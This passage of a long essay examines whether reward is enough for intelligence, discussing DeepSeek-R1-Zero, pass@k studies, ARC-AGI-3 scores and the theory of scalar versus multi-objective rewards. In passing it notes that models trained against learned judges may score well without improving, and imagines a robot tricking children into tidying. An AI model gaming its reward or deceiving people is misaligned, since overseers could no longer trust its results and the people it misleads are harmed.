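The simplest way for a language model to choose its output is to pick words according to their predicted probabilities. This gives the model a principle for choosing, but it favours likely words over good ones. Suppose that in a chess position 70% of amateurs take a pawn and 5% find the winning move. A model that predicts amateur games perfectly and chooses moves this way will take the pawn 70% of the time. A language model may do better if the text introduces the player as a grandmaster, because the people who wrote its training text were pursuing goals, and mentioning a goal makes words that serve it more probable. The objection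 is therefore correct about prediction "in isolation", as the article puts it, but human text contains many goals that a model can use.

Their other objection is that learning from human data is largely limited to what people have already done. A huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show an agent how to build a nut harvester. An agent can generalise from a record, but only imperfectly in a complex world, and it has to act to discover which gaps in its knowledge matter for its current problem. Silver and colleagues made a similar point about language. A salesperson learns which words sell, and nobody has yet written down the most effective way to talk about a new disease.

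The harvester example understates how much human text covers, which includes a great deal about engineers as well as squirrels. The objection is much stronger for problems that no one has solved, where one would expect reward to be useful.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a fairly clean experiment on what reward adds to a text predictor (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Developers usually train such a model on examples of good answers before reinforcement learning. The researchers skipped this step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

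The model received problems in mathematics, programming and logic, with instructions to write out its reasoning followed by an answer. A simple program computed the reward by comparing the answer with the known solution or running the code on test cases, and by checking that the reasoning was between the required markers. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training method compared them with one another. An answer with reward r has the advantage

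A = (r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0, ignoring the reward for format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

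Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score. The model also began to reason at much greater length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often.

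No one rewarded checking itself, but it presumably spread because answers that included it were right more often, which is the kind of effect the reward-is-enough hypothesis would lead one to expect. The model had learned that its own earlier steps were relevant enough to recheck.

R1-Zero's results also show what the reward left out. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did less well at writing and open-ended questions. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added conversational examples, further supervised training, and rewards from other models that had learned to judge helpfulness and safety. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%, while the AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%. The original reward also didn't depend on which language a step was in, although this mattered to readers.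 The researchers therefore added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the model slightly worse at the tasks.

Guo and colleagues used the learned judges only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because a model that trains longer against such a judge may find ways to score well without improving. They consider reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks whose results can't be reliably checked. So for much of what people care about, even this project relied on examples and learned judgements of quality.

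### Did the base model already have the ability?

R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaZero, but unlike AlphaZero it didn't begin with random moves. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their base model had seen a great deal of written reasoning, including some answers by OpenAI's models that had been posted on the web. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. This is close to Roitblat's complaint that reward selects but doesn't create.

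Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea using pass@k, a measure in which the model attempts a problem k times and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it succeeds on 80% of attempts at one and never at the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 40%, compared with 5% for the base model. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

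Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

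Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, and on one set of school mathematics problems the base model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25. Guesswork is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes its tests. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model, did extend the model's range. So text rather than reward widened what the model could do, although that text came from DeepSeek-R1 and was partly a product of reward.

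Other researchers dispute that this is a limit of reward as such. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weak. On some mathematics tests, where the base model was already strong, training didn't widen the range of problems it could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title.

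A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, could help when a model rarely succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a success only 1.6% of the time, so there is almost never anything to reinforce. Practice on easier problems may raise that rate enough for reward to have an effect. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model, and suggest that agents may need to interact with an environment over many turns. Their result is best read as a finding about the methods and scale of 2025.

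The dispute matters less for relevance than it seems to. A base model that finds the right line of reasoning once in 128 attempts can't reliably tell which attempt that was, so someone else has to check them all. A solution to the frame problem is supposed to avoid this kind of search. A trained model that goes to the right line at once has gained something important, even if the line was available before. But it no longer tries some other lines, and it may get stuck on a problem that needs one of them, like the squirrel that stopped registering leaf colour and then needed a nest.

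### ARC-AGI-3

In the experiments so far, someone stated the problem. Players of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, are not told the problem. The benchmark consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells, without instructions. The player chooses among a few actions, sees what changes, and has to work out what the actions do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with them, so trying everything scores poorly.

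At first, models could do almost nothing with them. The best score in the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model's successor. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task, for example by passing on observations and handling the record of earlier moves. The 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is neutral between companies, so it is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Context management largely means deciding what to keep from a long record, which is a judgement of relevance.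 The 37-point gap suggests that a good part of the difficulty lay in making these judgements, and that software around the model can handle some of them.

Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the view that a system with nothing at stake can't discover what matters in an unfamiliar game. The score is weaker evidence of open-ended competence, because people designed these games to be solvable with a handful of actions, and developers could practise on the published ones. We also can't tell from the score how much prediction and reward each contributed, because developers train such models with both.

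### Silver and Sutton against relying on human data

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the share of human data in this mixture has to shrink. They say that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the text that could still improve a strong model, and that human text doesn't contain new theorems and technologies anyway. Their preferred example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated another hundred million through its own attempts, so people wrote only about one in a thousand of the proofs.

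They also distrust rewards that come from experts who judge an action before seeing its results, because an agent can't discover a strategy that its judge undervalues. If an expert rates cake recipes by reading them, the agent learns what matters to people who read recipes. Ratings from people who ate the cake would be more useful. They would also let users adapt the reward to their own goals. Text can mislead in the same way. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and predicting that text more accurately would only have made it better at reproducing those explanations.

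Silver and Sutton concede that before language models, reinforcement learning agents mastered many simulated worlds with clear rewards, but not open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. Human text gave models the breadth to handle such problems. This is compatible with the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about what abilities are for, but it is harder to reconcile with the conjecture about learning by trial and error.

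In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton denied that predicting the next word is a real goal, because the prediction doesn't affect the world the words come from. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called having a goal a central part of the mind and, according to its summary, put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also argues that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*.

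This seems right about a model that has only learned to predict. It fits the base models of Yue and colleagues, which needed an outside check to find their own right answers. It is less convincing about R1-Zero, which learned to catch some of its mistakes. A model that plays an unfamiliar game to win also appears to have a goal by Sutton's own definition. (Whether a reward used in training becomes the model's aim is a separate matter.)

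Sutton can reply that such a model stops learning when its training stops. In the abstract of his talk *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025), he calls for agents in which every component keeps learning, because the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so whatever an agent has learned to treat as relevant will need revising. The squirrel that stopped testing nuts in a good year shows why this matters. But this is an argument for continual learning, and an agent could learn continually from prediction as well as from reward.

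Both men have since started companies. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to launch Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, aims to build agents that learn from experience and might one day run on 20 watts.

Models that begin with human text have kept getting more competent, which is the obvious reply to Silver and Sutton. On ARC-AGI-3, the best like-for-like score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. This doesn't refute Silver and Sutton, because they warned about progress from human data alone, and they could fairly cite the role of reinforcement learning as support. But no one has publicly shown comparable breadth in a system that started from random behaviour and learned only from reward. Reward is therefore probably not the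 only source of relevance, but it doesn't look dispensable either, given that it improved a base model that had scored 15.6% on the AIME.

A defender of the hypothesis might say that text prediction prepares a language model much as evolution equipped the gazelle to run from lions. The comparison is reasonable, but much of the relevance in a language model comes from people, who had hunger, rivals and deadlines and wrote about what mattered to them. Someone who thinks relevance requires an agent with something to lose may say that the model reflects these people's concerns and has none of its own.

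A system can use a distinction without sharing the concern that led someone to draw it. R1-Zero probably picked up the habit of checking its steps from human text, but the habit became common during training because a program rewarded answers that matched a list of correct answers. That procedure didn't require the model to care whether it was right.

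## Fitting several concerns into one number

A program can reward the right answer to a mathematics problem with a single number. A kitchen robot is harder to reward, because its owners want clean plates, dinner on time and safe children, and time spent on one of these goals leaves less for the others. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can still cover all these goals, for instance as a weighted sum. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that Sutton put it more bluntly after a talk in 2015, telling them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

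Their talk was about multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a separate reward for each objective. They then wrote a direct reply to "Reward Is Enough" with nine co-authors. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith et al., 2021) denies that the reward can be one number, though it does not object to reward maximisation itself.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

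Suppose the robot gets one score for cleaning and another for cooking, and can spend its day cleaning, cooking, or doing both. Switching between tasks wastes time, so doing both earns a lower total score than doing only one.

| Plan for the day | Cleaning | Cooking | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean all day | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: cook all day | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C: do some of each | 4 | 4 | 4 |

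Combining several objectives into one number is called scalarisation. The usual method is a weighted sum, here w × cleaning + (1 − w) × cooking, with w between 0 and 1. Plan C always gets 4. Plan A gets 10w and plan B gets 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5, so no value of w makes C the best plan. Negative weights could, but they would count cleaning and cooking as harms. However, a family that wants both done every day will judge each day by the lower of its two scores, which makes C the best plan.

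Vamplew and colleagues make the general point with the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one score without losing on another. Where the front curves inwards, as it does at C, no weighted sum selects the compromises there. Even when suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find. In the example, the robot cooks all day at w = 0.49 and cleans all day at w = 0.51. Vamplew and colleagues had this sort of difficulty in their own work on preventing harmful side effects, where for some problems finding a safe policy took much more tuning with a single reward than with several.

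The robot could also alternate between A and B. Its two scores would then average 5 each, better than C on both, but each day would score 0 by the family's test because there would be either no dinner or no clean plates. The family has to decide whether to average the daily test results, which gives 0 for alternating, or to apply the test to the average scores, which gives 5. An agent that receives only the test result each day can aim only for the average of those results.

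### Paying for the worse total

A designer can also use rewards that aren't weighted sums. For example, the robot could receive a reward each evening equal to the worse of its two totals for the day. This reward is a single number, and C maximises it.

Vamplew and colleagues object that with rewards of this kind, the robot learns slowly because it gets nothing until the evening, and that it has to know its running totals. The designer can avoid the delay, at least in this example, by giving the robot a reward at each step equal to any change in the worse total. If it has 3 points for cleaning and 2 for cooking, another point for cooking raises the worse total from 2 to 3 and earns a reward of 1, while another point for cleaning earns nothing. By the evening, these rewards add up to the same number as before.

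The robot has to keep track of both running totals because the kitchen may look the same whether cooking or cleaning is behind. With an hour left, it should cook in the first case and clean in the second. If each total can be any whole number from 0 to 10, there are 121 combinations, and the robot may have to respond to the same situation in the kitchen differently for each one. That is manageable, but every further objective scored this way multiplies the number of combinations by 11.

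Vamplew and colleagues argue that if the agent needs these totals anyway, it should learn from them directly. This is a sensible engineering argument, but their preferred agent also has a utility function, which turns the list of scores into one number when the agent has to choose. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the designer should combine the scores before the agent sees them or the agent should combine them afterwards.

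### Strict priorities and changing ones

Suppose the owners want the robot to prevent injuries first, and to consider cleanliness only when two plans are equally safe. This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words by their second letters only when the first letters match. A designer might try to imitate it by subtracting 1,000 for each injury. The robot would then accept an extra 0.5% chance of an injury in return for 6 points of cleanliness, because the added risk lowers its expected reward by only 5. With a penalty of a million, it would accept only much smaller risks, but with any finite penalty it would still accept a risk that was small enough.

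Vamplew and colleagues are right that a scalar can't represent this order, but it is less clear that anyone wants it. People who say that safety comes first still accept the small risk of boiling water with children in the house. Almost every movement near a child changes the risk slightly, so two plans would hardly ever be equally safe, and the plates would hardly ever affect the robot's choice.

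Their remaining complaint is that a single number makes it harder to adapt when priorities change. With a weight of 0.7 on cleaning and 0.3 on cooking, plans A, B and C are worth 7, 3 and 4. Suppose the family changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8. A robot that recorded the separate scores can work out at once that the plans are now worth 2, 8 and 4, and start cooking. It couldn't do this if it had recorded only the totals, because a total of 7 doesn't show how many points came from cleaning and how many from cooking. Some multi-objective agents also learn good policies for many possible weightings in advance.

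The robot with a single reward can still see the plates and the dinner, though, and it may have learned to predict both, as Dreamer learned to predict its observations. It would then have to relearn only how they affect reward. Vamplew and colleagues grant that it could keep its model of the world, but point out that it would act badly until it had seen enough of the new rewards. This gives lists a real advantage, though they require more computation. But the advantage applies only when the weights change on objectives that someone has already listed. If the family starts to mind the noise, a robot with scores for cleaning and cooking is no better prepared than one with a single reward.

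### The five axioms

These cases are awkward for one number, but they don't show exactly which goals it can express. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues does. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. They then ask when a Markov reward can express these preferences, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest step. The answer is exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms, for any histories or gambles A, B and C:

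- Completeness: either A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
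- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

When all five hold, every history has a value u that satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history h with the step t in front of it, r(t) is the reward for that step, γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can differ from step to step, and the empty history has value 0. Suppose two histories have values 10 and 4, and a step with reward 1 and discount 0.9 is added to the front of each. The longer histories have values 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, so the difference between them shrinks from 6 to 5.4, a factor of 0.9.

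The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the first four axioms are enough to give every outcome a value whose average the agent should maximise. Bowling and colleagues note that these four are also enough to define a reward, which is the change in the value of the history at each step. Rewarding changes in the worse total is an example. Temporal indifference adds only that the reward need not depend on earlier steps.

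The family that judges each day by its worse score breaks only this axiom. Suppose one afternoon brings 3 points for cleaning and 4 for cooking, and another brings 4 for cleaning and 3 for cooking. Both afternoons are worth 3. If an hour of cleaning worth 1 point comes before each, the first day ends with scores of 4 and 4 and is worth 4, while the second ends with 5 and 3 and is worth 3. The extra hour changes the difference in value from 0 to 1, which no discount can do.

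Silver and colleagues don't need to assume temporal indifference, because in their set-up the reward can depend on the whole history. So a family that wants dinner and clean plates every day isn't a counterexample to their view, as long as the robot can remember enough. A serious counterexample would have to involve preferences that violate one of the other four axioms.

### A limit on the average

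Bowling and colleagues find such a case in constraints. They mention a self-driving taxi that runs between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its owner wants as many fares as possible, as long as the taxi on average uses no more energy than the solar panels at its depot supply. It can spend a day in three ways:

| Day | Fares | Energy left over |
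|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | 3 | −1 |
| Charging | 0 | 1 |

The owner prefers a steady day to a hard one, because the hard day breaks the limit. If each is mixed half and half with a charging day, the steady mixture averages 0.5 fares with 0.5 units of energy left over, and the hard mixture averages 1.5 fares with no energy left over. Both mixtures stay within the limit, so the owner now prefers the one with the hard day, which brings more fares, and this reversal violates independence.

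The limit also breaks continuity. Suppose a slow day brings 0.5 fares and leaves no energy over, so that it is worse than a steady day but better than a hard one. Any gamble between a steady day and a hard one, even one with a 99% chance of a steady day, exceeds the limit on average and is therefore worse than the slow day. A certain steady day is better than the slow day, so no gamble between steady and hard is exactly as good as the slow day.

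Here the fault lies with the owner's goal, not the axiom. Suppose the owner tosses a coin once to choose between the two kinds of day. If it comes up heads, the taxi has its hard day and the charging day never happens. Energy from a day that didn't happen can't run the taxi, so it seems odd that the mere possibility of that day should make the hard day acceptable. The goal seems even less reasonable if the limit concerns accidents, since nobody would excuse a crash because the taxi would have driven carefully had the coin landed the other way.

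But if "half and half" means alternate days, the taxi can use on Tuesday what it stored on Monday. The owner is choosing between pairs of days, and the limit applies to each pair's total. A hard day and a charging day make a better pair than a steady day and a charging day, and the owner doesn't have to compare a steady day with a hard one in isolation. The same is true of a company with a thousand taxis, where the relevant history is the whole fleet's. In both cases, the apparent violation came from describing the outcomes too narrowly.

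This solution doesn't work when people care about the chances themselves. A parent with two children and only one sweet may not mind which child gets it, but still think it fairer to toss a coin than to pick one. Independence implies that tossing the coin is no better than picking. Alternating between plans A and B has the same structure if the family looks at the average scores, because each plan alone is then equally bad, but an even mixture is good.

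A defender of the axiom can answer that "got the sweet by a fair toss" and "got the sweet because a parent picked her" are different outcomes, and that independence holds once the history includes the toss. This is reasonable for the sweet. But if we can redescribe outcomes whenever someone's preferences break an axiom, no preferences can violate the axioms, and the claim that every goal fits into one number becomes as hard to test as the explanations that Roitblat compared to Dr Pangloss's. A reward based on the redescribed outcomes also requires the agent to detect whether the toss was fair.

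### Values without a common scale

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. It allows someone to be indifferent between two options, but not to find them incomparable. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable.

To test whether two options are equally good, philosophers imagine a small improvement to one of them. If a judge is indifferent between a strict sentence and a merciful one, a slight advantage, such as less paperwork for the merciful one, should settle the matter. If the judge still has no preference, the two sentences weren't equally good. A single number for each sentence can't represent this, because two numbers are either unequal from the start or become unequal when one increases slightly.

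A list of scores can represent preferences that leave some plans incomparable. Suppose one plan is better than another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Then plan A, with scores (10, 0), and plan B, with scores (0, 10), are incomparable. Raising A's first score to 11 improves A but still leaves it incomparable with B. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann showed how to do utility theory without completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared.

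An agent has to act even when its options are incomparable. If it picks A, an observer can't tell from this whether it preferred A, was indifferent, or had no preference and chose arbitrarily. But incomparability can still affect behaviour, and so matters to a theory of intelligent behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory, whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. A system that keeps the objectives separate can detect that it has no way to trade them off, and can ask a person or shut down safely. If the parrot is already flying into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its choice for review later.

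That is a good reason to keep the scores apart, but a single number can produce nearly the same behavior. The designer could give the agent a small penalty for asking and a large one for choosing something that people later reject, so that it would ask when it was uncertain enough. This approach treats incomparability as uncertainty about what people will say. That fits the factory fairly well but fits the judge poorly, since the judge may know everything about both sentences and still find that neither is better.

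### Cutlery drawers, cellars and locked doors

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start with a task and ask whether a Markov reward can express it. In the simplest case, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if those policies, and no others, get the highest return. The paper gives two kinds of task that no Markov reward can express.

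In the more instructive kind, a robot puts away the knives and then the forks, each in either the left or the right drawer. The owners only care that the knives and forks are in different drawers. When the robot picks up the forks, it can't see where the knives are, so a Markov reward assigns one amount each to knives left, knives right, forks left and forks right. Together, the two acceptable policies earn each of these four amounts once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both do better than the unacceptable ones.

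Adding a little state fixes this. If the robot observes which drawer holds the knives, the designer can reward it for putting the forks in the other one. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others published a general procedure for doing this in 2022. They also show that the original task violates temporal indifference. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for much the same reason when the robot knows only its position, and remembering its last move would fix it.

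The other kind of counterexample concerns situations that never arise. Suppose the owners want the robot to leave the cellar door shut, and also to switch on the light if it is ever in the cellar. A robot that always leaves the door shut never enters the cellar, so it earns the same return whether or not it would switch on the light. Memory doesn't help, because the robot's history is the same either way. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, because they treat goals as preferences about what happens.

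That seems fair if the cellar is out of reach, but designers are seldom sure of that. The CoinRun agents never encountered a coin away from the wall in training, yet how they would respond to one turned out to matter a good deal.

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each of many small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these worlds, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. Tasks were less likely to have one when their acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two worlds without having one that works in both, so a designer has to know which world the agent will be in.

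Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter requirement. They define a task as a ranking of all policies from best to worst, and a reward must reproduce the whole ranking. They prove that a Markov reward can do this for several objectives only if the ranking is equivalent to ranking policies by a weighted sum of those objectives. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes ranking policies by strict priorities among objectives, by their lowest average score on any objective, by how many targets they reach, or by one score subject to a limit on another.

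Skalse and Abate get similar results for caution about risk. Most people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by maximising the average of something like the square root of the total. The certain 5 then scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble ½√11 ≈ 1.66. For someone who already has 100, however, the certain 5 scores √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.27, so the gamble is slightly better. The right choice depends on earlier gains, which a Markov reward ignores. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, no Markov reward can turn the return into its square root or into any of the usual cautious measures. Silver and colleagues list risk aversion among the things a scalar reward can represent, but they can defend that claim only for rewards that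 take account of the past.

The paper's most interesting tasks for the question of relevance are the ones Skalse and Abate call modal. An example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. The agent must avoid getting stuck, but it doesn't have to go back. A designer who knows the house can easily express this by penalising the robot for going through any door that locks behind it. But no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every house, because going through the same kind of door is harmless in one house and irreversible in another.

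A defender of reward can reasonably reply that a robot gets no more reward for cleaning once it locks itself out of the kitchen, so a robot that learns the layout of its house will learn, without being told, to avoid doors that lock behind it. The reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts that abilities arise this way. The reply fails only where getting stuck doesn't reduce the reward, as when the robot has finished for the day and its owners want to use it elsewhere tomorrow.

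Skalse and Abate also acknowledge that much depends on how they define a task. If the task is only to follow one policy, with a fixed action for each situation, there is always a Markov reward that makes that policy the best. They prefer to define a task as a complete ranking of policies, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex world, so it matters how the reward ranks the mediocre ones. A designer who writes a reward for one known policy has also already worked out what the agent should do. Silver and colleagues set aside this trivial method of rewarding exactly the desired behaviour.

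### Lists have limits too

Even a list of rewards may not express everything. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards, lists of rewards and formulas of temporal logic, which describe what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. Several of these can each express a task that the others can't. The most expressive ones can rank policies in almost any way, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no one can optimise them in general. One method based on lists needs a separate reward for every combination of a situation, an action and the next situation to reach its full expressive power, which means 400 rewards for only ten situations and four actions.

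*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) makes a modest and more promising extension by dropping continuity and keeping the other classic axioms. Preferences then correspond to a list of rewards in strict order of priority, as with the robot that puts injuries before plates. The paper identifies a simple condition under which a second reward becomes necessary. The best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, which is not true under constraints like the taxi owner's. So strict priorities preserve much of the theory, although they are a questionable goal for a kitchen robot.

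### Hunger, thirst and dopamine

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. If lists of rewards are better, evolution should have produced animals that use them, and the researchers think it has. Few animals pursue reproductive success, the one thing that evolution selects for. They eat when hungry, drink when thirsty, avoid pain, and seek company and sex. Even a single nutrient such as salt produces several signals, from receptors on the tongue, from swallowing, and from detectors of how concentrated the blood is.

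Animals clearly have several drives. The question is whether something in the brain combines them into one number. Vamplew and colleagues say that pain and hunger can't share a reward signal, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This argument is weak because a discounted sum of rewards already combines events at different times, and a prediction of that sum will drop sharply at the sight of a predator and slowly as a meal becomes overdue.

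Vamplew and colleagues also cite evidence that values change with an animal's needs. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, appears to represent the value of possible rewards. It responds more strongly to food when the animal is hungry, and the value of drinking rises when the animal is thirsty. Some researchers think this region represents all values in a common currency. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the exchange rate between this currency and the animal's needs keeps changing, and they think this limits any account with a single objective.

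The changing rate is still compatible with a single reward. Suppose food is worth 10 to a hungry squirrel and 1 to a full one. If hunger is part of the situation, as it is for any squirrel that can feel it, one fixed rule covers both cases. Some researchers compute an artificial agent's reward from bodily needs in this way. The evidence does rule out giving food the same value regardless of the animal's condition.

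Neurons release dopamine in response to many kinds of reward, but dopamine seems to correspond to the prediction error in temporal-difference learning and not to the reward itself, because an animal that fully expects its food releases none when the food arrives. Vamplew and colleagues count this as evidence against a single objective. It could equally be evidence for one, since the error in the squirrel's table was a single number that came from a single reward. They answer that the same chemical can carry different signals in different places. They cite a model of the brain by Steven Byrnes with three kinds of dopamine signal, one for errors in predicting reward, one for errors in carrying out movements, and one for a kind of learning that has correct answers. If Byrnes is right, the fact that all these signals use dopamine isn't evidence that the brain reduces reward to a single number.

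The best argument for a common currency is that an agent has to choose between its concerns. A hungry and thirsty squirrel can't go to the oak and the stream at the same time, so something has to settle where it goes. If its choices between food and water satisfy the axioms, it will choose exactly as if it were maximising one number. But its brain may not calculate that number. It could let the strongest drive win, or follow a rule such as "drink first in hot weather", and still choose consistently most of the time. It could also learn about food and water separately and combine what it has learned only when it chooses. A squirrel that learned this way would know the way to the stream the first time it was really thirsty, because it would have noticed the water on days when it didn't want any.

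This last arrangement is close to what Vamplew and colleagues recommend for machines. They concede that an agent with one external reward might develop separate internal rewards, much as evolution produced animals with several drives. But the agent would have to change its own structure to do so, and they expect that designers can more easily build the separate rewards in. So the biology supports keeping several signals for learning, but it leaves open whether a single number could account for what the animal does.

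### What several rewards do for relevance

Given these results, the reward hypothesis is probably false if taken literally, as a claim about everything people mean by goals. People seem to want fair chances and limits on averages, and to hold values that can't be compared, and each of these breaks an axiom unless someone redescribes the outcomes. The hypothesis is true if it covers only preferences that satisfy the four classic axioms and the reward may depend on the past.

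The reward-is-enough hypothesis is less vulnerable to this objection because it needs only one suitable goal. Vamplew and colleagues accept it for knowledge, learning and imitation but contest it for language, arguing that a speaker may want to persuade someone and also keep that person's trust. But trust also helps the speaker reach its goals later. A robot that tricks the children into tidying up today will have more trouble with them tomorrow, so a reward for cleanliness alone gives it some reason to be honest. If the robot will never see the children again, that reason disappears, and a designer who still wants it to be honest has to reward honesty separately.

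Adding a reward can make more features relevant, as the aim of saving time did for Rakow's self-driving car. But a list of rewards can leave things out, just as a single sum can. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to put a meaningful number on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A designer who lists rewards separately can put off deciding how much a scuffed wall matters, but still has to think of including it.

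Replacing a single reward with a list also does not make rewards matter more to the agent. A robot with separate scores for cleaning and cooking has two quantities that its behaviour tends to increase, but it still loses nothing of its own when either falls. Having more drives would not give the robot what it lacks, though critics of reward sometimes point to the many drives of animals as if it would. A bacterium that needed only sugar would die without it, while a robot with ten scores could fail on all of them and be switched on again the next morning.

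## Whether a reward can lead to new concerns

A robot with ten scores instead of one still has only the goals its designer chose, whereas people develop new goals of their own. For example, someone who takes up running to lose weight may keep running for its own sake long after losing the weight. Whether an agent with a fixed reward could do something similar affects how well it would cope with situations that no one defined in advance.

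Silver and colleagues use their pebble collector to show how many activities a fixed reward can lead to. Besides studying tides and founding a company, the collector might invent tools and quarry stone to shape new pebbles. Each activity makes further things relevant. For example, a company has to pay its staff, so tax law would matter to the collector too.

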